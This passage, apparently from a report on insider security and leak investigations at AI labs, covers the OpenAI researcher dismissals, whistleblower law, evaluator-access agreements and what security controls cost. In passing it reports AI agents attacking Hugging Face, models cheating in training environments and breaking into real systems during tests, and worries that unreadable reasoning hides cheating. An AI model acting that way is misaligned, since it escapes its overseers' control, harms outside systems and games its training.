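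The fingerprints matter less now that prosecutors say they have found hundreds of audio files on the engineer's own computer. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026) reports that the October 27 indictment charges him only with intercepting conversations. The files therefore bear directly on the charge. But OpenAI did not know about them on September 30 and had to treat the recorder as possibly the only evidence.

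Camera footage also expires. If an office keeps it for 30 days, footage from September 1 disappears on October 1, the day after OpenAI found the recorder. A court would need saved footage to settle how often cameras filmed the engineer near the room. Reports based on the complaint already differ on the number. Báo Quảng Ninh's *Kỹ sư OpenAI bị bắt* gives about six times, while The Korea Times gives nearly a dozen.

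Careful records matter even more for the second recorder, which came from the bag he left in another room. He later collected the bag from lost property and reported some items missing, but did not mention a recorder, according to India TV's *Saudi man planted recording device at OpenAI HQ in US*. Prosecutors may treat that silence as a sign of guilt. The defence may ask who opened the bag, whether anyone filmed the opening, and what happened to the other missing items. Having two people open the bag together and list its contents would answer most of these questions.

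Investigators also need to examine a device before they describe it as suspicious. According to *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*, by Metz and Mekelburg, prosecutors mentioned several electronic devices at the engineer's home, and his lawyers replied that these monitored the heating, the water and the cat's litter box. An examiner can check that explanation by reading what is stored on each device, if nobody has reset it.

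## Fair process, personal phones and protected reports

On Sunday the examiner searches the image of the engineer's old laptop. She has found no malicious software so far, but she finds a message the engineer sent three weeks ago to a researcher at an outside group that tests AI models for safety. "The new model writes down much less of its reasoning," the engineer wrote. "Would your tests still catch it cheating?" The engineer attached no files but did reveal something about an unreleased model. The company's response should depend on what kind of act that was.

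### Four descriptions of one message

Theft is taking protected information for the benefit of anyone but its owner. Under federal criminal law on trade secrets, the thief must also intend to harm the owner or know that the theft will do so. Unauthorised sharing is giving information to someone the company has not cleared, whatever the motive. An employer can punish it, but it is often not a crime. Authorised outside collaboration is sharing approved by someone with the authority to do so. Legally protected reporting is disclosure that a statute protects because of who receives it, what it concerns and what the sender reasonably believes.

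| Description | What would make it fit the message | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | The researcher was about to join a rival and had promised her a job there | Payments, job offers, their other messages |
| Unauthorised sharing | Nobody had cleared him to hear about the model | The compartment's membership list and the rules in force that day |
| Authorised collaboration | Her manager had asked her to arrange tests with his group | The manager, and the contract with the group |
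| Protected report | She wanted him to pass a warning in confidence to a public official | Her own account, which a lawyer should take |

Her words are the same in every row, so reading the message more closely will not help much. More than one description can also fit. An engineer with permission to discuss testing methods can stray in a single sentence into the model's design, which the permission may not cover. The company should put such permissions in writing, because after a leak the two sides will probably remember a conversation differently.

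### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang in autumn 2026 involved questions like these. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, when METR investigated the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Balesni also worked on that investigation, and was trying to get AI companies to agree not to build models whose written reasoning people cannot read, since this reasoning is one of the few ways to see what a model is doing. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use.

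On September 1 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened a leak investigation within weeks. Security investigators called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Balesni said the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' chats with him on the messaging app Signal. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, and METR had contracted him to help read the agents' logs. He denies leaking anything confidential to The Information.

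The investigators saw that some of the three had set these chats to delete messages automatically. A week later, OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. on the same day and fired them. Korbak wrote that a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building. By October 1, Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) had reported campaigners' protests.

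OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". In an October 9 statement, which The Indian Express (2026) prints in full, it added that it had uncovered "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. It denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns and said it would remain forgiving of good-faith mistakes. It also told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

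The researchers dispute this, and each reports hearing a different reason.

| Researcher | Reason he or she reports | His or her answer | What OpenAI has said on the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, including through "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job | Signal was not an approved channel, but its use was not the only reason |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission to talk to Greenblatt and removed company secrets first | The violations went beyond work with evaluators |
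| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked | It had no problem with the access itself |

Wang's explanation is unusually easy to check. According to Financial Express, she told colleagues and the public that the executive's messages appeared among her own in her phone's mail app. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a joint letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's safety committees, says that she clicked on a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. If she asked IT nearly a year earlier to remove her access, there should be a record of the request. OpenAI's reply about the access makes her case more puzzling, because an earlier company statement, quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, referred to its policies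 on "accessing and handling" sensitive information.

Much of Korbak's case depends on how clear the rules were. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the letter describes the Hugging Face investigation as unprecedented, with internal policies "being developed in real time". Both could be true, because a company can have a clear general rule on confidentiality but no settled rule on what its contact person may text an auditor. A weakness in Balesni's defence is that he decided for himself which details were secret enough to remove, and an honest researcher can misjudge that.

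All three say they never received a written explanation and never gave company secrets to outsiders. They also mention rumours that they had shared a memo written for the board, and say nobody put that allegation to them. OpenAI's October 9 statement does not address the complaint about written reasons. The company said it keeps individual employment matters private. That is a good reason not to publish the evidence, but it does not justify withholding the allegations from the people accused.

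The public therefore does not know which information OpenAI thinks the researchers mishandled, who received it or which rule covered it. The public also does not know who leaked to The Information, who decided to dismiss the researchers, or whether OpenAI limited their access in the week between examining the phones and firing them. Without these facts, an outsider cannot judge whether the dismissals were justified.

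Twenty House Democrats sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, 11 sets of questions on October 29, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI could fire them for it, and requested answers by November 13. Neither a reply nor a lawsuit by the researchers had become public by late November.

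The questions may never be answered. In 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had written the memo on Chinese infiltration, and his colleague Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted at the time that it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked.

### Who may receive a protected report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It bars developers of the largest AI models from punishing certain employees for disclosing a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act itself. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger or breach exists. To count as catastrophic, the risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single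 incident.

The act covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The three OpenAI researchers could plausibly claim to be in this group, while the engineer who maintains training code might not. The act protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem, but not reports to an outside researcher. California's older whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees generally, but it concerns suspected breaches of law and has a similar list of recipients.

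Talking to METR would therefore probably not count as a protected report under SB 53, even for a researcher whose job includes it, though raising the same concern with a manager might. According to Constantin, the lawmakers' letter describes two OpenAI employees who warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives are the right people to receive such a warning under the act, but the warning would also have to meet its standard of danger. Balesni says he discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive, but a proposal about future model designs may not describe a specific danger.

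An employee who sues under SB 53 must first show that a protected report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. A dated list of allegations, written before the decision, is much better evidence of this than a manager's memory, so a company that gives its reasons only orally weakens its defence.

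Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. OpenAI employees who prefer to report outside the company can go to the California Attorney General, an official recipient of such reports who is already suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. OpenAI disputes the allegations, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*.

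The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 adds a narrower protection. It shields people from liability under trade-secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The disclosure to an official may be indirect, so a message that passes through a researcher might qualify. The engineer's message probably would not, because she mentioned no official and no violation. The immunity does not cover breaking into a system to get the document, and it does not by itself prevent a company from firing the person who disclosed it.

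The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with colleagues from both parties, would go further. It would protect contractors as well as employees, and would cover reports of security weaknesses that could let foreigners acquire AI technology. Workers could seek reinstatement and double back pay. Congress would have to pass the bill before it could protect anyone, which may be why the House Democrats asked Altman for a promise.

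An investigator can break these rules by accident. If he finds that the engineer has written to a lawyer or a regulator, he should stop reading and hand the matter to counsel outside the investigation. He should not ask her whom she has complained to, since the question alone could frighten her into silence.

### Asking for a personal phone

A company can usually search a laptop it owns if its policy allows it. A personal phone is different because it also holds messages from the owner's family, doctor and lawyer. Section 980 of California's Labor Code restricts what employers may demand from personal "social media", which it defines to include text messages and email. An employer generally may not ask an employee for the password to a personal account or ask them to open the account in front of a manager.

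An exception for misconduct investigations lets the employer ask an employee to hand over content that it reasonably believes is relevant, but the employer may use that content only for the investigation or a related proceeding. OpenAI's request could well have been lawful if the company had reasonable grounds to connect the chats with the leak. The exception more clearly covers a request for one conversation than a request to unlock a whole phone. Also, an employee who agrees because she fears for her job does not agree very freely.

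The officer in the Friday case should name the conversation and the dates he needs. The engineer can open that conversation herself, with an adviser beside her, and the officer can photograph only the relevant messages. If she refuses, he should record the refusal and look for the same facts in company systems. A refusal is weak evidence of guilt, because many honest people would refuse.

The disappearing messages are weak evidence too. Korbak told the Journal that Silicon Valley considers the setting "basic security best practice", and people who discuss unreleased models have an obvious reason to keep less on their phones in case of theft. But OpenAI's best argument on this point is that deleted messages can't clear anyone either, so a company that lets its staff discuss sensitive work with outsiders can fairly require a channel that keeps a record. Such a company has to provide a channel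 that works and announce the rule before it punishes anyone for breaking it.

### Suspicion by nationality

An investigator who doesn't know a suspect's motive may infer one from her place of birth. The US Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from November 2018 to February 2022, is the best-known warning of this risk. MIT Technology Review analysed 77 of its cases in December 2021 and found that nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage and about a quarter had been convicted. Neither figure proves bias, since the programme was aimed at China and many cases were still open or involved defendants abroad. But only about a quarter of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Many of the scientists among the defendants were instead accused of failing to disclose funding or affiliations.

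Prosecutors dropped some of these cases. They charged Gang Chen, an MIT professor, in January 2021 over his ties to China and dropped the charges a year later. In a 2015 case closer to the engineer's, prosecutors accused the physicist Xiaoxing Xi of sending Chinese colleagues the design of an American device called a pocket heater. They dropped the case after other physicists explained that his emails concerned a different device. The investigators had misread ordinary scientific correspondence, and a physicist on their team could have told them so before the arrest.

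The damage also reaches people who are never accused. In a survey of about 1,300 US-based scientists of Chinese descent, published in 2023 by Yu Xie and colleagues, 72 percent said they did not feel safe as researchers in the United States. Worried scientists may have been more likely to answer, so the true share could be lower.

The counterargument is that foreign states do recruit employees, and often look for people with ties to the country. In 2021, a US jury convicted Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer, of plotting to steal aviation secrets. He had courted a GE Aviation engineer through an invitation to give a talk at a Chinese university. Governments can also pressure employees through family abroad. A security team would be negligent to ignore these risks.

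Nationality is still a poor test. In the earlier example of a company of 5,000, if employees from one country were ten times as likely as average to be malicious, their risk would be 1 percent instead of 0.1 percent, and 99 of every 100 would be innocent. A company that watched only its Saudi employees would also have missed Ahmad Abouammo, a US citizen and former Twitter employee whom a jury convicted in 2022 of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia.

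Federal law prohibits discrimination at work by national origin and, in hiring and firing, often by citizenship too. Export rules are a partial exception, because a company may need a licence to show controlled technology to some foreign nationals. Otherwise, the company should ask everyone with the same access the same questions: which outside jobs they hold, who has offered them money, and whether anyone has pressured their relatives. An employee who reports such an approach should get help and should not automatically lose access. If people lose their projects for reporting, they will stop doing it, and the company will lose its best chance of hearing about a recruiter early.

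### What a fair investigation needs

Most of the elements of a fair process follow from the mistakes it has to prevent.

An investigation that starts with one leaked article can turn into a search through months of private messages, until the investigator finds some broken rule. A written scope makes this harder. It should name the suspected act, the rule, the dates, the accounts and the devices. The investigator may extend it only by writing down the new evidence that justifies the extension. In the engineer's case, the scope on Friday was the copying of the training repository. Her message to the outside researcher is a separate matter, and the company should not use it to make the first suspicion look stronger.

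The person who decides a case should have no stake in the disagreement behind it. The extent of METR's access had caused friction at OpenAI, according to the Hindustan Times account. Korbak said he had worried internally that METR would get too little. Mia Glaese, a vice president, wanted to make sure outside groups could not see OpenAI's intellectual property. Both positions are reasonable, but nobody who had argued for either should decide whether Korbak had shared too much. An outside lawyer or a director could review the case instead. The company pays the lawyer, so the review would not be fully independent, but it would avoid the most direct conflict of interest.

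Like the temporary outbound limits, restrictions on a suspect should expire unless the reviewer renews them, perhaps every five working days. The whole inquiry might have a 30-day limit. A rigid deadline would help a thief who encrypts everything, so the reviewer should be able to extend it when specific work remains, such as examining a second laptop.

The suspect also needs a chance to answer after the company has secured the devices and the dangerous access, but before it makes a finding. She should get the allegations in writing, with enough detail to check them, including the document, the date and the rule she allegedly broke. Investigators can withhold the identity of a colleague who gave a tip. They can also hear her account before showing her the logs, as the officer did on Saturday. Her answer can save the company from an embarrassing error with very little effort. Somebody could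 have searched for Wang's request to the IT department in a few minutes, and the three could have replied to the claim about the board memo if anyone had raised it.

A company that suspects several people who talk to each other has a good reason to hold their first interviews at the same time, so that no one can warn the rest. That reason does not cover simultaneous dismissal meetings if the employees already know about the investigation. The researchers OpenAI fired had known for a week that it was investigating them, and it could have used that week to give them the allegations and read their answers.

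If the inquiry clears the engineer, the company should restore her access that day, except for permissions she no longer needs. Whoever told colleagues she was under suspicion should tell them she has been cleared. The security team should also mark the alert as false in its records. Otherwise the next analyst may see a "previous incident" beside her name and count it against her.

### Approved channels for outsiders

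A company can prevent some disputes by agreeing in advance what outsiders may see and whom they may talk to. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that METR staff would get "employee-like access", including hardware, office space and internal tools. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic told its employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures, which the company considers especially likely to leak.

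That exclusion makes sense for security, but it removes some of the information most relevant to the dispute at OpenAI, where the researchers feared that new architectures would make models' reasoning harder to read. METR can test whether a finished model's reasoning is readable, but it will find it harder to warn about a design the company is still considering.

Altman promised similar access on September 12, but the agreements OpenAI announced on November 16 are narrower. The blogger thezvi explains how in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quoting the terms at length.

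| Assessor and company | What it may examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and systems, and information from staff | No model architectures, among other excluded categories |
| METR at OpenAI, first phase | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, with its checkpoints and monitoring records | One training run; a second assessment still needs agreement |
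| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they may speak to |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |

A fourth group, Goodfire, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find faults during training. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI controls too much of what all four will investigate. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assignment is less extensive than METR proposed. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI also says assessors may receive source code, but only where an evaluation needs it.

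The rules on talking to outside assessors matter most to employees. If an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews with employees help assessors find their blind spots, and that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack. There is a security reason to keep Slack closed, since an intruder reached company-wide channels there in 2023. The approved list is harder to defend, because an employee worried about her own manager will not want the company in the conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors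 can ask to speak to more people.

Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings. It also lets the company keep an awkward fact out of a report by declining to confirm it, although Apollo may then disclose that OpenAI declined. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but it cannot request them merely because a finding is unfavourable.

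Even generous access does not make an assessor a legally protected recipient of reports. The company should explain this to its staff and give them contact details for both the attorney general and the assessor. It should also name someone who can answer questions about doubtful cases within a day. The engineer's message is a doubtful case because she described how a model behaves, which METR could presumably hear at Anthropic, but a competent researcher might guess something about the architecture from her description.

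## What the restrictions cost staff and research

An engineer loses very little by waiting a day to learn whether she may describe a model's behaviour to an outside tester, but the company loses a lot if a thousand researchers, nearly all of them innocent, wait like this every week. Permanent controls restrict staff even when the company has no evidence against them, so the total burden is C from the earlier formula multiplied by the number of staff.

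The costs come in several forms, and AI companies have published figures for very few of them.

| Cost | Public evidence from AI companies | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for approval | Apparently none | |
| Duplicated work | Apparently none | |
| Lost discussion between teams | Complaints about OpenAI's compartments | Unnamed staff |
| Engineers moved to security | About 150 at Anthropic; a quarter of production engineers at OpenAI | Anthropic; one unnamed person |
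| Delayed training | At least six weeks at Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Workarounds | Apparently none, though researchers have counted them in other workplaces | |
| Harm to morale and hiring | Individual accounts | Current and former staff |

The only figures are the number of engineers and the number of weeks, and outsiders can't check either. They also measure how much effort a company put into security rather than how much research it lost.

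### Ten thousand hours of waiting

To illustrate how much working time might be lost to waiting, suppose a company has 1,000 researchers who each make 10 access requests a month and wait four hours for each answer. Researchers can usually do something else in the meantime, so assume they lose only a quarter of the wait.

- Requests: 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 a month
- Hours lost: 10,000 × 4 × 0.25 = 10,000 a month
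- Full-time posts, at 160 hours a month: 10,000 / 160 = about 62

If software immediately approves 80 percent of the 10,000 monthly requests, only 2,000 still wait, and the time lost to waiting falls to 2,000 hours a month, or about 12 full-time jobs. At five minutes a request, the time approvers spend on reviews also falls, from 833 hours a month to 167.

The saving is this large only if easy requests used to wait as long as hard ones. If the easy 80 percent waited two hours and the rest waited 12, the average would still be four hours. But the 2,000 hard requests would account for 6,000 lost hours, which automation doesn't reduce. A company that tracks only its average wait would not anticipate the smaller saving.

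The weakest part of the example is the assumption that a researcher loses a quarter of the wait. A researcher waiting for a dataset can read or write code in the meantime, but one waiting for permission to repair a crashed training run may lose the whole four hours. If 1,000 processors also sit idle for that time, at $3 an hour each, the wait costs $12,000, far more than the researcher's time.

Automatic approval also gives access to an intruder who has stolen an employee's account, so it suits requests for less valuable material that approvers nearly always grant. The company can identify these requests from its own records. If approvers granted all 3,000 requests of one kind last year, staff waited for reviews that led to no refusals, although the wait may have discouraged a few people from asking.

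### "Everything or nothing"

The best-known complaint about compartments at an AI company comes from a person familiar with OpenAI's tents, quoted in the Financial Times in July 2025, who said the rules had become so tight that employees had "everything or nothing". The person added that OpenAI had since got better at giving people access to the parts they needed. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that the system frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. It quotes the Financial Times elsewhere, so the two reports may rely on the same few people. Neither indicates how much work slowed.

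The complaint is that the divisions are too coarse. A researcher who needs one result from a tented project has to join the whole project or do without the result. If she joins, her account can access far more than she needs, so coarse divisions harm security as well as research.

Compartments also hide failed experiments, which rarely appear in the summaries teams send each other, so another team may repeat them. Suppose the invented company runs 2,000 experiments a month at $50,000 each. If 1 percent of them unknowingly repeat earlier work, that wastes $1 million a month. The 10,000 hours of waiting would cost $1.5 million at $150 an hour, so duplication could cost almost as much without anybody noticing. A research director who already belongs to many compartments could estimate the rate by comparing a sample of experiments across them.

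Lost discussion is the hardest of these costs to estimate, because nobody can count the ideas it would have produced. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to keep a fairly open research culture, partly to attract staff and partly because they expect it to lead to breakthroughs, according to the Reuters report carried by NDTV. The loss extends to outsiders' safety work. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that companies' need to hide intellectual property is one reason outside evaluators have not received the full employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised.

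Restrictions could either hurt or help morale and hiring. City AM describes concern about xenophobia in positions of high trust, in an industry where a large share of technical staff are of Asian descent. Dismissals over leaks may also make people afraid to speak. But weak security has also upset staff, and some at OpenAI complained about it for years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that many recruits chose the company because of some responsible practice it was known for. He has an interest in saying so, and he doesn't say how often that practice was security. Without figures on resignations or refused job offers, it is impossible to tell whether the harm or the benefit is larger.

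### Engineers moved to security

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) is the fullest published account of how a security drive affected other work. Anthropic reports that it began the drive in early April 2026 and gave it priority over other work, including research, where necessary. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers moved from training models to working on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

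If all 150 engineers were away from their usual work for two to three months, the drive took 300 to 450 engineer-months. The invented company loses that much time to waiting in five to seven months. The comparison is crude, but it suggests that a one-off effort to make access safer and faster can save as much engineering time as it took within a year. Anthropic has not said how much of its drive went toward this kind of improvement.

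Insiders were only part of the reason for the drive. Anthropic said that its Mythos model had become a target for well-resourced attackers, that its own use of AI agents had outgrown traditional access controls and monitoring, and that security could not keep up with new infrastructure. Some of the changes protect against both people and programs. The company reduced the number of human and automated accounts with permanent access to model weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default.

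Several other interruptions in 2026 had nothing to do with employees. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement-learning environments (the simulated tasks on which it trains models) for about a month because models were learning to cheat in them. In the summer, it paused the riskier environments for several weeks after its models broke into real computer systems during tests. Counting these interruptions as disruptions from insider security would greatly overstate how much restricting staff disrupts work.

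The evidence on OpenAI is thinner. Reuters's only source for the August reassignment of a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers said that Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees product development, ordered it. Reuters didn't report how many engineers that was, how long they stayed or what work they left undone. The move came a month after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so misbehaving agents were probably at least part of the reason. In November OpenAI announced a further security sprint with Cathedral, the start-up that had hacked Anthropic.

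Anthropic delayed training a model, which affected research more directly. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, citing the company's October 2026 stock-market filing, reports that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training a new model by more than a month to protect its weights and intellectual property from theft. On November 30, Amodei said the delay was at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. He said that no incident had prompted it, that more than 100 additional employees were moving to safety projects, and that the company had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues. He also said the delay was partly meant to improve alignment, so not all six weeks can be attributed to security.

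### How slow controls produce workarounds

People may break a security rule if following it takes too much effort. For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they followed or ignored security rules. They concluded that employees weigh the effort of each rule against its benefits and have a limited willingness to make that effort for the company. Each new demand uses up some of that willingness, and when it runs out, employees start ignoring rules.

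If this is right, a pointless rule does harm even when it is quick to follow. A researcher who has to confirm her identity six times a day to open files that aren't sensitive would have less patience for the rule against copying weights. Seventeen interviews can suggest how this happens, but they can't show how large the effect is.

*Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) analysed 118 interviews at a multinational company. Many staff who found the official rules unworkable still cared about security and had invented their own precautions without the security team's knowledge. *Prevalence of Sharing Access Credentials in Electronic Medical Records* (Hassidim et al., 2017) surveyed 299 medical staff, and nearly three quarters said they had obtained a colleague's password. Students and interns often said they did this because they had no account of their own or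 because their account's permissions didn't cover their duties.

In *Research: Why Employees Violate Cybersecurity Policies* (2022), Posey and Shoss asked more than 330 remote workers to report on their behaviour for two weeks. Two thirds broke a security policy at least once. They committed about 85 percent of the knowing violations to get their own or somebody else's work done, and only 3 percent to do harm. They broke more rules on stressful days.

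All of these figures are self-reported, and hospital wards differ from research laboratories. But the conditions that led to workarounds are common at AI companies, where staff with urgent work wait for access they expect to get eventually. A researcher might borrow a colleague's open session or keep a private copy of a file in case she needs it again. This may be how some weights ended up on laptops.

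At the invented company, if 1 percent of delayed requests led to an unrecorded copy, 10,000 delayed requests a month would produce 100 such copies. Automatically approving 80 percent of the requests would reduce that to 20. Faster approval can therefore improve security as well as save time. It should also reduce false alarms, because sending oneself a file to avoid a delay closely resembles theft in the monitoring data, and using someone else's session records the activity under the wrong name.

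### Can a company in a race afford security?

Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that in such tense competition AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". He was describing what matters to the people who run these companies, and he may not have meant to defend it. His post is too short to be a full argument, but it needs roughly these premises:

1. The leading companies are so close together that a few weeks or months can change their order.
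2. A company that falls behind loses a lot of money and influence.
3. Serious security slows a company down enough to matter in such a race.
4. Its rivals will not slow down with it.
5. The company would lose more by falling behind than it can expect to lose through theft.
6. So a leading company will not give up speed for security.

The first two are well supported. Amodei says only a few months usually separate the leading US companies, and their lead over Chinese models rarely exceeds six to 12 months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic's filing warned investors that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. Companies have legal reasons to list every risk in such filings, but Amodei also wrote of "costly delays" in his November essay, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing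 the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

The conclusion also has some support as a description of OpenAI. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that when two employees warned of poor monitoring during tests, executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. That exchange concerned the risk from models, not from staff, but the executives did choose speed over security.

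Anthropic's six-week delay is evidence that a company can give up time to protect its weights before any rival agrees to do the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check the new one, and that the company kept releasing products in the meantime. The article still accepts that some part of the schedule moved, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic had also just raised $81 billion by selling shares, so it could withstand a delay that a weaker company might not survive. Its share price rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, but this proves little, because index funds had to buy the shares that day. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down much further unless the whole industry does.

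Critics of the fifth premise can point out that a company also loses its lead if its work is stolen. In the waiting example, losing the time of 62 out of 1,000 researchers makes a year's work take about three and a half weeks longer, if progress depends only on their hours. Suppose the company is 13 weeks ahead and a theft would wipe out the whole lead. As a rough estimate, the controls then save more of the lead than they use up, on average, if they lower the chance of such a theft during the year by more than 27 percentage points (3.5 / 13). If 80 percent of requests are approved automatically, the delay shrinks to less than five days and the required reduction to about 5 percentage points.

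This reply is weaker from the company's point of view than from the public's. If a foreign state steals the weights for its own use, the company may lose few customers, while other people suffer most of the harm. The company may not notice the theft, but it notices a late product immediately. DePue said that AI leaders care more about speed than about safety from America's greatest adversaries. A company that counts only its own losses could rationally choose too little security, which is an argument for regulation more than for better management.

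The third premise is the weakest, because a company can choose narrow controls. The strictest rules need to cover only the weights, the most valuable research ideas and the few accounts with access to everything. Most engineers never need to copy a model's weights, so forbidding it doesn't interfere with their work. Narrow controls don't help as much with research ideas, for the same reasons that compartments are awkward in research. They also take a lot of work to set up if the company began with one large shared repository.

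That work may get harder with time. A company with 40 projects has 780 pairs that might depend on each other, and one with 200 has 19,900. Most pairs have no connection, but whoever separates the projects has to find the ones that do. Adding security late also means reassigning people in the middle of other work, as both OpenAI and Anthropic did. Frenkel and colleagues quote Joshua Saxe as saying that OpenAI "focused more on beating its competitors than securing its infrastructure". Saxe is not a neutral judge, because his firm, Abundant Security, sells AI security.

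Nobody has shown that late repairs cost more in total. A young company that secures everything will spend money on systems it soon throws away, and AI has made some repairs much faster. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said an AI agent found 13 security problems on his personal website in about 15 minutes and dealt with them in another hour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026). But repairing a system later doesn't undo any copying of files that has already happened. It is therefore sensible to protect the weights and the main research ideas first, because their loss would be irreversible, and to leave tidying up ordinary code until later.

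DePue's argument is therefore convincing against controls that delay everyone, but much less so against controls that add little delay, and a company can change how long people have to wait.

### Making access quicker

Removing permissions that nobody uses disrupts work the least. If an engineer has not opened a project for 90 days, she probably won't notice losing access, and she can ask for it back. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI uses AI models to search its systems for excessive permissions, among other weaknesses. Its models also sort almost all security alerts before analysts see them, while people remain responsible for high-impact decisions.

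A company can approve access for each role in advance, so that a new training engineer has what she needs on her first day without making 20 requests. Anthropic's security plans in spring 2025 included "per-role permission sets" and several levels of clearance, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Anthropic will begin sweeping offices for hidden devices*. Somebody has to review the roles every few months, adding any dataset that most people in a role request and removing any folder that hardly anyone in it has opened. The request records help with this.

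Short access grants reduce the harm a stolen account can do, but very short ones take up too much of researchers' time. A researcher who uses a dataset every working day for six weeks would need at least 30 requests if each grant lasted four hours. If she lost an hour to each request, she would lose most of a working week. For ordinary data, the grant can last as long as the project and end automatically when she leaves it. For model weights, a grant of a few hours is still reasonable, because few people need access and a theft would be so damaging.

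An engineer repairing a failed run at 3 a.m. can't wait until morning for approval, so she needs emergency ("break-glass") access. It should require a stated reason and last perhaps an hour. The system should immediately notify the compartment's owner and the security team, and on the next working day someone who doesn't report to her should review what she did. Only people on the night rota should have this access. It should not allow them to copy weights out or change access lists, because a review the next day can't undo either.

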